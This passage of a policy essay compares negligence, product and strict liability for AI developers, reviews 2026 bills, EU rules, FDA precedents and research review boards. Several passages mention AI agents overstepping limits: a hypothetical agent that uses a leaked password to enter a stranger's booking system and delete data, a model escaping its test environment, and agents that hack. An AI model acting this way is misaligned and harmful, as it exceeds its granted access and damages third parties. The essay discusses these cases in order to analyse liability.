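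Negligence may also cover more cases than Weil's argument suggests. In a 1990 decision about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. Some AI accidents look similar. In a case about OpenAI's July break-in, a jury could ask whether a reasonable developer would have built a stronger barrier around the test.

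A jury is free to find that releasing a model at all was careless. Courts rarely decide cases this way because they would have to weigh all of a product's benefits against all of its risks, which pre-deployment reviewers also find difficult.

Another worry is that people other than the developer also need to be careful. Axios lists the cloud provider, the company that customised an agent and the user who gave it a task. If the developer always pays, the user has less reason to watch the agent. Courts can reduce this problem by making careless users pay a share, but they then have to decide who was careless, which strict liability was supposed to avoid.

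Some legislators have proposed standards close to negligence. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. But under the bill's text on congress.wiki, a victim who sues over a system's design must show that the developer failed to use reasonable care.

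The choice depends mostly on how much danger remains after a developer has taken all reasonable precautions. For a chatbot that misstates the law, little danger probably remains, and negligence liability seems adequate. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that developers cannot fully anticipate what an autonomous system will do. Weil's argument becomes stronger as the potential harm from such a system becomes more serious.

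### What a victim would have to prove

In California, a victim who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury, according to a legislative analysis of *AB 316*. Several proposals from 2026 would make parts of this easier to prove. The Future of Life Institute published its two model bills for state legislatures in July. At the end of September, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. On October 7, Rep. Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

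California's AB 316, which is already law, stops a defendant from arguing that the AI acted on its own. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else (JD Supra, *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*). Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would give other states a similar rule. They would also void contracts in which a developer makes its business customers cover its liability.

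The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could matter a great deal, because courts may currently decide that a developer owed third parties no duty.

Stanciuc reports that the draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill would require proof of neither carelessness nor a defect for the disasters it covers. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot see the evidence they would need for such proof, because it is inside a few companies.

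The Future of Life Institute's more modest *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, settling a question that has divided courts. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the Florida court in *Garcia* did let a product claim over a chatbot's design proceed.

But calling a model a product does not make its developer pay for every accident. Most American courts treat a design as defective only if the maker could have used a reasonable, safer one, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. The bill keeps each state's test for a defect but also has courts consider, among other things, whether a person could in practice have stopped the model in time and how thoroughly and independently the developer had tested it.

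The most valuable provision for victims may be the requirement that developers keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce these records, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer, which would leave it little reason to destroy unfavorable test results.

The bill's summary describes a law for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the text also covers anyone who controls a sufficiently capable model, however little computing power went into it.

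Hawley and Murphy would still require some form of fault for liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. A Taiwanese report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), describes a lower threshold for developer liability. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. That knowledge should be easy to prove against companies that test their models' hacking skills and publish the scores. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence case.

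The senators' bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and let federal and state attorneys general prosecute. Murphy said executives could go to prison. Prison might worry an executive more than damages the company pays, but prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing on September 30, also suggested letting consumers sue under the hacking law when an agent attacks them. He would reserve strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths from such incidents, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

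The proposals help victims less with proving causation. Under the catastrophic harm bill, a victim would still have to show that a frontier model caused the harm. If several developers contributed to the model, the victim could collect all the damages from one of them, which could then recover shares from the others. A developer that released a model's weights would stay liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of the model. Under the product bill, a developer that blamed a customer's changes would have to prove that the changes caused the harm and that it could not reasonably have foreseen them.

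The catastrophic harm bill applies only after 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The victims of an accident that killed 99 people would have to rely on ordinary law. The bill also adds up the deaths that one developer's models cause over twelve months, so 100 unrelated deaths could qualify. This means the first family to sue might not know for months whether it had to prove fault.

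### What changes in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that enter the market after December 9, 2026. Victims do not have to prove fault, but they must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product.

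The directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely.

However, only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for property they use exclusively for work or data they use professionally. A maker also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. The directive therefore covers unforeseen harms much less fully than Weil's rule would.

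A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed by the European Commission in 2022, would have helped with some claims outside the product rules, such as those brought by businesses or by victims of discrimination. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused what the AI did.

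The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it expected no agreement on it. Business groups had argued that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered enough, and the Commission was trying to cut regulation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, interprets both directives as recognizing that people harmed by AI have trouble obtaining evidence. Without the AI Liability Directive, European businesses have to rely on national laws, which vary.

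### An agent that damages a stranger's system

Suppose a freight broker in Ohio uses an AI agent to book cheap warehouse space. The agent finds a leaked password, logs in to the booking system of a warehouse company that has never dealt with the broker or the agent's developer, and deletes the existing bookings to free up a slot. The warehouse company spends $1 million restoring its system, loses $2 million in sales, and sues the developer.

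The table assumes that the warehouse can prove the agent caused its loss and that the law recognises that loss. For product liability, it also assumes that the Future of Life Institute's product bill is in force. The strict liability column applies Weil's rule, without the size limits in the catastrophic harm bill.

| What happened before the accident | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability |
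|---|---|---|---|
| Tests showed the agent using leaked passwords, and the developer skipped a cheap fix | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| The developer tested thoroughly and found nothing, and no known fix would have worked | Developer pays nothing | Developer probably pays nothing | Developer pays |
| The developer cannot produce its test records | Warehouse may lose for lack of evidence | Court may assume the records would have hurt the developer | Developer pays |
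| The broker turned off a step that required human approval, against clear instructions | Broker probably pays | Developer may share the bill if it should have expected this | Developer pays, and may recover a share from the broker |

Weil and supporters of negligence disagree about the second row. Supporters of negligence would say that the developer did nothing wrong. Weil would answer that the warehouse did nothing wrong either, and that only the developer chose to release such an agent. The developer can also spread the $3 million over all its customers, while the warehouse may have to lay people off.

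Even under strict liability, the warehouse might recover nothing. American courts often refuse to compensate plaintiffs for purely financial losses when they had no prior relationship with the defendant, and courts disagree about whether deleted data count as damaged property. The Hawley–Murphy bill could help, because the hacking law already counts the cost of restoring data and revenue lost during an interruption as losses. But it would help only in a case like the first row, where the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. The catastrophic harm bill would not apply to a $3 million loss unless the developer's models had done far more damage elsewhere that year. The CLAIM Act looks more promising in a case like the second row, if its final text covers such losses.

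In Europe, the warehouse could not claim under the revised directive because it is a company. If the agent had instead wiped a family's photographs from a home computer, the family could claim, and the court might presume that the agent was defective.

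## The case for combining them, and for trading one for the other

A law could require developers to pass a review and still let victims sue them. It could instead make approval a defence, which would largely protect developers that pass from liability. These designs give developers different reasons to be careful, though people often describe both as combining review with liability. If developers can still lose a lawsuit after approval, they have a legal reason to fix dangers that the reviewer missed, and a complete defence would remove that reason.

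Economists call it joint use when review and liability both apply in full. Making approval a defence against liability is closer to trading liability for review, and lawyers call the resulting protection a safe harbour.

### Why a minimum standard and lawsuits can work together

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) explains why society generally gains from using both regulation and liability. A minimum standard makes companies that do not fear lawsuits take some care, and liability gives other companies a reason to do more than the minimum.

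Suppose two companies sell AI agents. One agent books travel, and a serious failure would cost travellers $100 million in total, mostly through individual losses too small to sue over. The other runs payroll for large employers, and a serious failure would cost them $400 million. Either agent has a 5% chance of failing if its maker does nothing. For $2 million, a company can block its agent from acting on suspicious instructions, which cuts the chance to 2%. For another $3 million, the company can have a person approve every large transaction, which cuts the chance further to 1%.

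The block is worth its cost for both agents. Human approval is worth its cost only for payroll, where it prevents $4 million of expected harm, compared with the $1 million it prevents for travel. A regulator that does not know which company is more dangerous does best by requiring the block from both. Under strict liability, the travel company expects to pay for only 40% of any harm it causes, while the payroll company expects to pay for all of it because it has a few large customers with lawyers.

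| Policy | Travel company | Payroll company | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requiring the block | Block: $4 million | Block: $10 million | $14 million |
| Liability | Nothing: $5 million | Block and human approval: $9 million | $14 million |
| Rule and liability | Block: $4 million | Block and human approval: $9 million | $13 million |
| Rule, with compliance as a complete defence | Block: $4 million | Block: $10 million | $14 million |

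Each figure is the cost of precautions plus the expected remaining harm. The rule makes the travel company install a block it would otherwise skip, and liability makes the payroll company add human approval that the rule does not require. If complying with the rule were a complete defence, the payroll company would stop at the block, and society would be no better off than with the rule alone. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that a regulator's standard will be too low for unusually dangerous companies, and that such a defence removes their reason to exceed it.

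Combining the two helps only if the payroll company expects to pay for enough of the harm. Human approval costs it $3 million and prevents $4 million of expected harm, so the company will adopt it only if it expects to pay for more than 75% of that harm. A frontier developer whose model does damage that nobody can trace may expect to pay for a much smaller share, and lawsuits would then add nothing to the rule.

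In Shavell's model, the best minimum standard is lower when companies also face lawsuits. Without that liability, a regulator worried about payroll might require every company to use human approval, which would waste money on travel bookings. If the risk of lawsuits already leads the payroll company to use human approval, the regulator can require less.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (final version 1990), gives a separate argument for using regulation and liability together, which holds even if victims always sue and companies can always pay. A company facing a negligence claim has to guess how much care a court will require, and the uncertainty can lead it to take too much care or too little.

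For example, if the developer of the flaw-finding model thinks there is only a 35% chance that a court would call it careless for leaving out the $2 million filter, it expects to pay 35% of the $5 million expected harm, or $1.75 million, so it skips the filter. If every court would require the filter, but one in three would also require an outside consultant's report that does nothing for safety, a developer that has the filter but not the report expects to pay about $333,000 for the 1% risk that remains, so it will pay up to that much for the report.

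A rule that requires the filter solves the first problem. Kolstad and colleagues found that such a rule should require less care than it would if it were the only protection, because the fear of lawsuits still leads companies to do more than the rule requires. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, completed the proof by adding one mild assumption. But a minimum standard doesn't stop developers from paying for the useless report. For that, courts would have to accept that following the rule counts as reasonable care, which is an argument for a safe harbour.

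The case for using both review and liability extends beyond negligence cases where it is uncertain how courts will rule. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers injuries such as death, for which damages never fully compensate the victim, and finds that the best policy may use both methods when potential victims can also affect their own exposure to harm. A rough example is a parent deciding whether to rely on a medical app for a child's dose.

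Some AI proposals already use liability to supplement regulation. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill would add strict liability without displacing negligence claims, product claims or any agency's powers. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a federal evaluation that cannot block a release should be backed by liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor".

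Using both methods has a drawback not included in these models. When a developer tells a reviewer about a worrying test result, it creates a document that a victim's lawyer may later obtain. If the risk of lawsuits makes developers less candid with reviewers, liability can weaken review. Legislators could protect what developers tell reviewers, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence.

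### Ball's proposal: certification for protection

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, proposed the best-known version of the trade in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under the proposal, a government commission licenses private bodies that write safety and security standards. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which then audits the developer about once a year. As long as the developer meets the standards, people cannot sue it in tort for harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

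Ball compares AI developers to other companies whose products criminals use. If a fraudster calls thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay when badly maintained lines start a fire, but not when a customer uses its power to commit a crime. The comparison is reasonable when a model drafts an ordinary email for a fraudster, but less convincing when the model writes the attack itself, because a phone company does not help compose its customers' calls and a developer can train its model to refuse.

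A developer loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it fails to keep to the standards. The protection also doesn't cover harm from a model that acts against its developer's wishes, or from the developer's own use. For example, Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escapes from its test environment and defrauds strangers. So the victim of a break-in like OpenAI's in July 2026 could still sue.

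Ball prefers private bodies because a government agency may not keep up with the technology and would attract every group with something to gain from slowing it down. For example, a profession might lobby to require a licensed human to check any AI output that competes with its members' work. The commission would therefore have narrow powers, mostly over the private bodies' licences. Ball would have these bodies certify companies rather than individual models, because a leading model becomes ordinary within months. A certified developer would not have to wait for approval before each release, so this review is much lighter than licensing.

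Critics ask what would stop private bodies from competing for customers by being lax. Ball answers that the commission can revoke a body's licence, which ends the protection of every developer the body covers. That penalty may be too severe for anyone to use. If one body had certified three of the five frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. An official might well issue a warning instead.

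One commentator would require each private body to put up money that it would lose if its standards prove careless, since the threat of losing future fees may not deter it enough. The money could also go to victims. The commentator also wants the bodies to publish their tests and results, and to let the public try to defeat a model's safeguards around the time of its release.

Ball and the commentator also disagree about very large harms. Ball would allow a cut-off, such as $500 million in property damage, above which the protection weakens or ends. The commentator thinks a cut-off is essential and should be far lower, at two or three times the median American verdict among those above $10 million, or roughly $48 million to $71 million. A low cut-off gives developers more reason to be careful, but it also reduces the protection they get in exchange for certification, so some may not join.

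Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a different trade in June 2025, when she introduced the RISE Act. VentureBeat described it as the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a requirement to disclose how they train and specify their models. Disclosure helps doctors and engineers judge when to trust a model they use. But a developer can accurately describe a dangerous model, so disclosure is a much weaker reason than a good review to shield the developer from liability.

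### Approval as an answer to an unreliable jury

Ball's argument is mostly about who should answer for misuse. Alexander's defence of research boards offers another reason for a trade: juries cannot easily tell bad luck from carelessness, especially when each side can pay an expert to say what it needs. A researcher with board approval can point to a decision that other experts made before anyone knew the outcome.

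Reviewing a model before deployment is valuable because the reviewer's judgment can't be skewed by knowing that an accident happened. People who know this tend to think the accident was easier to foresee than it was.

The argument is strongest where defendants gain little from taking a risk. Suppose a study has a 1% chance of causing a death, a court would award $10 million, and juries would hold half of careful researchers liable. The researcher's expected liability is then $50,000, which could easily stop an unfunded study but would not delay the release of a frontier model. A $10 billion claim might still worry a developer, but the developer can weigh that risk against revenue from the model, which a hospital researcher usually doesn't have.

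Alexander's argument also depends on the reviewer being a better judge than the jury. That seems likely for a drug trial, since a board of doctors and scientists can recognise a reasonable dose. But the reviewer of a frontier model may have had only a few weeks with a system that nobody fully understands. If it approves the model because it did not think of the test that would have revealed the fault, the approval gives a jury very little evidence about whether the developer was careful.

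A legislature can give approval some weight in court without making it a complete defence. In most American courts, complying with a safety regulation is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. A law could go further and presume that an approved developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise. This would protect developers from some bad verdicts, but a victim with strong evidence, such as an engineer's email warning about the fault, could still win. A defence could also cover only the dangers that the reviewer examined, which would give developers a reason to show the reviewer their worst results.

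### What American law did with devices and drugs

The United States has tried both arrangements in medicine. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bars many lawsuits over the riskiest medical devices, but usually not those over brand-name drugs.

In 1996 a doctor was widening a blocked artery in Charles Riegel's heart when the balloon catheter burst. Riegel needed emergency surgery and later sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law. Medtronic argued that the FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval. A 1976 federal law bars states from setting device safety "requirements" that differ from or add to federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Medtronic, holding that a state's negligence and strict liability rules count as "requirements" because a jury that faults an approved design is in effect demanding a different one.

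Under the ruling, patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's own rules, for example by making a catheter that did not match the approved design. But in an earlier case the Court had barred claims that a company deceived the FDA to get a device onto the market, leaving the agency to punish the deceit. Ball's proposal is better for victims on this point, because deceit ends the protection.

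The Court gave far less protection to devices that pass a lighter review. The FDA clears most devices as substantially equivalent to something already on sale, without the careful look at safety that full approval involves. In 1996, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Court allowed lawsuits over a device cleared this way. It noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average clearance and 1,200 hours on a full approval.

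In a drug case, however, FDA approval of the label did not shield the manufacturer from liability. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine, and a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a method that can let it enter an artery. She developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not forbid that method. A jury found the warning inadequate, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

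The statute on drugs had no clause like the one on devices, and the majority would not infer one. The majority also noted that Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. Manufacturers learn about injuries after a drug is on sale, while the FDA had limited resources to monitor about 11,000 drugs. The majority thought that lawsuits revealed hidden dangers and gave companies a reason to disclose them. Two years later, the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who have to copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen it on their own.

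These cases suggest that a defence makes more sense when the reviewer has examined the product thoroughly and the manufacturer cannot later change it on its own. AI developers are usually closer to Wyeth, because they can add a filter overnight and can see in their own logs how a model fails long before an outside reviewer would know. Protecting a developer that released its model only because the government missed a deadline would reward it for a review nobody completed.

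### What happened when devices moved to lighter review

The difference in legal protection may help explain a surprising result about medical devices. Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device into a class with lighter review. *Regulating the Innovators* compares how these types changed after each move with how other types, whose rules stayed the same, changed over the same period. Rogers used text analysis to assemble data on inventions, new companies, prices and injuries.

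After the FDA relaxed its review of some types of medical devices, more and better new technology appeared in those types than in the comparison types. Much of the increase came from small and inexperienced companies. More companies entered the market, and procedures that used the devices became cheaper.

Rogers found no measurable rise in deaths and serious injuries from defective devices, and for some types of device the injury rate fell significantly. Rogers thinks companies paid more attention to safety because lighter review left them more exposed to lawsuits. When a device moves from full approval to clearance, its manufacturer loses the protection of *Riegel*, so lawsuits over its design can now cost the company a great deal.

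This is probably the best available evidence that a trade can go wrong, although the explanation is less certain than the result. Better devices may have reduced injuries without any effect from liability. The legal change was also smaller for devices that moved from clearance to no review, because their manufacturers could already be sued and lost only the chance to tell a jury that the FDA had cleared the product.

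The FDA also chose which devices to move, and it presumably chose ones it considered fairly safe. The study therefore doesn't show that a new heart valve, or a model that can help design a virus, needs no review. A lawsuit is also much easier after an injury from a faulty device than after an attack in which someone used several models, because the patient's hospital keeps records and the patient's lawyer can identify the manufacturer.

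The study provides even less evidence against using review and liability together. A device that leaves full approval gets lighter review and more exposure to lawsuits at the same time, so Rogers could not observe the effect of strict review when patients can also sue freely. The result does challenge the assumption that a product with heavy review and protection from lawsuits must be safer than one with light review and no such protection.

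### The SAFE AI Act

Of the current proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining pre-deployment review with liability. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it stronger than either the MONITOR or the FRONTIER Act. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

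The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The warehouse whose bookings a stranger's agent deleted could probably use this provision, even though it had no contract with the developer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, adds that developers would face civil penalties for violations and that states could adopt stronger protections. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", and Shavell's model also treats a regulator's standard as a minimum.

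Approval would still matter in court. A developer would surely tell a jury that government evaluators had worked inside the company and approved the model. The victim's lawyer would want to know what else they had seen, so Congress would need to decide whether the evaluators' notes could be used as evidence.

Hashim and colleagues see delay as the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill passed in early 2027, developers would not face most of its requirements until the second half of 2028. Until then, victims would depend largely on existing state law, which is a good reason not to displace it early.

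### The Senate talks

In September 2026, a small group of senators tried to negotiate a different package. The main participants were John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws and given developers a duty of care to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reports that a developer could go to federal court to challenge a government decision to block its model.

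A duty of care sounds like negligence law, but the senators were also considering letting an official enforce it. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The government could then enforce the duty before anyone was hurt, but victims would receive no compensation unless they could also sue for a breach.

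Whether they could sue might have depended on a few words in the clause on state law. Senators had published no text. A clause that overrode only state statutes on AI would leave ordinary negligence claims alone, but one that barred state "requirements" for AI models could be read much more broadly after *Riegel*, where the Supreme Court read the same word to bar a patient's lawsuit. If Congress wants to keep lawsuits, it should say so expressly.

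The talks soon ran into a dispute over how far the bill should go, which Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* while still calling the bill the most likely route to a law that year. There was also a dispute over who would run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that by September 16, the time to act before the November election had essentially run out.

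*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), by the same reporters, said on September 29 that negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, so the committee could not vote on a bill until after the election. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

Other members kept working on review and liability separately. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the Commerce Committee's top Democrat released a framework for catastrophic AI risks on October 7, the same day Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act.

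Support for overriding state law has weakened since the summer. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed displacing some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft, the Great American AI Act, covered topics from AI literacy to international standards, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's rules for frontier models as the most important part for many developers. By December, none of the three main frontier bills would have displaced stronger state laws.

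### State records that victims could use

State laws already combine review and liability, though less deliberately. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

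Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

State officials enforce these laws, but the records could also help private victims. Suppose a developer promises in its published framework that a person will check any agent that can delete data, then releases such an agent without the check. A company that loses its data could use the framework to show that the precaution was practical and that the developer knew it was needed. An earlier incident report could show that the developer should have foreseen the accident, and an auditor's warning could show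 that it had time to act.

Victims may have to sue before they see the most useful records. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a victim would normally need a court order to obtain one. Anyone can read a published framework, which gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. A promise of "appropriate" human oversight is much harder to breach than a promise of a check before every deletion.

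California's officials can influence how much detail they receive. If they accept vague frameworks, they will have less to check and victims will have less to use in court. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

Good records can also protect a developer. A developer that kept its promises, reported incidents promptly and passed a serious audit has strong evidence of reasonable care. This gives it some of the protection of a safe harbour, but a victim can still show the jury what the auditor missed.

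## Do review boards prevent harm? The record of research ethics committees

Institutional review boards (IRBs) have judged proposed experiments on people for about sixty years, but hardly anyone has measured how many injuries they have prevented. Researchers know much more about the burdens the boards impose. Critics can therefore point to particular delays, while defenders have to argue that injuries would have happened without review.

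### How the boards grew

Before the 1960s, American doctors mostly decided for themselves what they could do to research subjects. In *From Oversight to Overkill*, Whitney describes how the cancer researcher Chester Southam injected patients with cancer cells to see what would happen. At Willowbrook, a state institution in New York, researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities. In 1966 James Shannon, the head of the National Institutes of Health, began requiring committees to review federally funded research.

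In the best-known case of research abuse, the US Public Health Service followed black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 and left them untreated so that it could study the disease. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, complained for years. An official panel of experts considered his complaint but let the study continue, and it ended only after the press exposed it in 1972. The scandal did more than any other to establish review boards, and Congress made review a legal requirement in 1974.

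Whitney considers the next 24 years a golden age. The boards could be overprotective, but most of their members were doctors who understood the research. Then, between 1998 and 2001, federal regulators suspended studies at about a dozen leading research centres, often over poor record-keeping. Duke's board, for example, had not properly recorded whether enough members attended its meetings.

Johns Hopkins had to stop most of its studies in 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma experiment. The law professor David Hyman notes that until that June, one Hopkins board, meeting every two weeks, had to approve 800 new studies a year. That is about 30 per meeting, which seems far too many to read carefully. But the regulators concentrated on missing minutes and the use of subcommittees. Hyman complains that they spent no time on whether better minutes would have saved the volunteer.

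Universities responded by hiring compliance staff. The office that supports Northwestern's board grew from two people in the late 1990s to 45 in 2007. Schrag (2011) also writes that universities tightened their controls after harsh federal enforcement, though social scientists had objected to the committees since the 1960s. According to Whitney, doctors and clergy lost control of the boards to administrators whose main job was to keep the university out of trouble.

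### The heart attack trial

The critics' best-known example is ISIS-2, a trial that tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, on about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Together the drugs cut deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over five weeks by 42%. British doctors could get consent by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form in the middle of a heart attack. Britain enrolled about 6,000 patients, and the United States, with roughly four times as many people, enrolled about 400.

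Whitney and Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, used the trial to show how one could estimate the deaths that a delay causes. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their calculation:

Deaths = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in use of the treatment

For ISIS-2, the estimate was 6,538 deaths in the United States alone (19,633 patients × 5.6 percentage points × 8 months × 75%).

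The eight-month delay is the least certain of these numbers. The trial enrolled about 511 patients a month across all countries, including 177 in Britain and only 12 in the United States, and took 33.5 months to fill. If American doctors had also enrolled 177 a month, it would have filled about eight months sooner. If they had matched Britain's rate per head of population, it would have filled 20 months sooner, and the formula would give about 16,300 deaths. The trial's organisers preferred a cautious estimate of six months, which gives about 4,900. All three estimates of the delay assume that the consent rules explain the whole difference between the countries, which Whitney and Schneider admit they cannot prove.

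Hunter's first objection is that researchers should ask for informed consent whether or not a board makes them, so the time it takes shouldn't be counted against review. That is true of consent in general, but it doesn't justify the length of the American form. A considerate doctor with no board to satisfy would probably not have given four pages to someone with chest pain. Long forms may not inform people better, either. When Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna gave people consent forms of different lengths for the same hypothetical drug study, those with the shortest form understood it best and were more likely to notice that the drug might be dangerous for them.

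Hunter also objects to judging review by a single trial, especially such a successful one. Delaying a trial of a drug that turns out to be useless causes no deaths. Researchers waiting for approval of one study can work on another, so total research hardly falls. In New South Wales in 2012, applications spent an average of 77 days in review, including 32 days back with the researchers. A delay of that length to ISIS-2 would mean 2,087 deaths, but Hunter thinks the real toll across all research is far smaller.

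That is a good answer for an ordinary study waiting to start. It works less well for ISIS-2, which was delayed after it had started, when the staff had to keep the trial going and could not move on to other work. It also works less well when the delayed study is much more valuable than what the researchers do in the meantime.

Whitney (2012), in *The Python's Embrace*, gives a second example, the SUPPORT trial, which compared ways of helping very premature babies to breathe. All 18 boards that reviewed it required consent, although doctors routinely used the same treatments without it. Recruitment took 48 months. Whitney says it would have taken 18 if the trial had also enrolled three-quarters of the eligible babies it missed. The mothers of the missed babies were less likely to be white or insured, and the babies were more likely to die, so the results applied less well to the families at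 greatest risk.

In *Research Censorship on Campus*, Annas argues for keeping the boards and reforming them, using what is almost certainly the same trial as an example. He cites research conducted with "drastically deficient consent" on extremely premature newborns. In 2013 federal regulators found that SUPPORT's consent forms had failed to warn parents about foreseeable risks, including blindness and death. If both criticisms are right, the boards slowed the trial by insisting on consent and then approved forms that left out the risks parents most needed to know about.

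In his review of Whitney's book, Alexander guesses at a much larger figure for deaths from delay, between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year, though he says his confidence is low. Whitney and Schneider never calculated an annual total. Alexander based his guess partly on ISIS-2 and partly on an Australian estimate that a two-month review caused 60 deaths. That estimate assumes that delaying one cancer trial held back a sixth of a year's progress against all cancers. Calculating an annual total would require the four numbers in the formula for every successful study, and nobody seems to have collected them.

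### The Michigan checklist

The other famous case involves a checklist for preventing infections when doctors put a tube into one of a patient's large veins. Its steps included washing hands and wearing a sterile gown and gloves. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins wanted to test it and other safety measures in intensive care units across Michigan. He applied to the Hopkins board in September 2003, and the board exempted the study from review.

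The hospitals introduced the measures between March 2004 and September 2005. Infections fell by 66% within three months. The surgeon Atul Gawande wrote, in an article that CBS News excerpted, that more than 1,500 lives were saved in the first 18 months.

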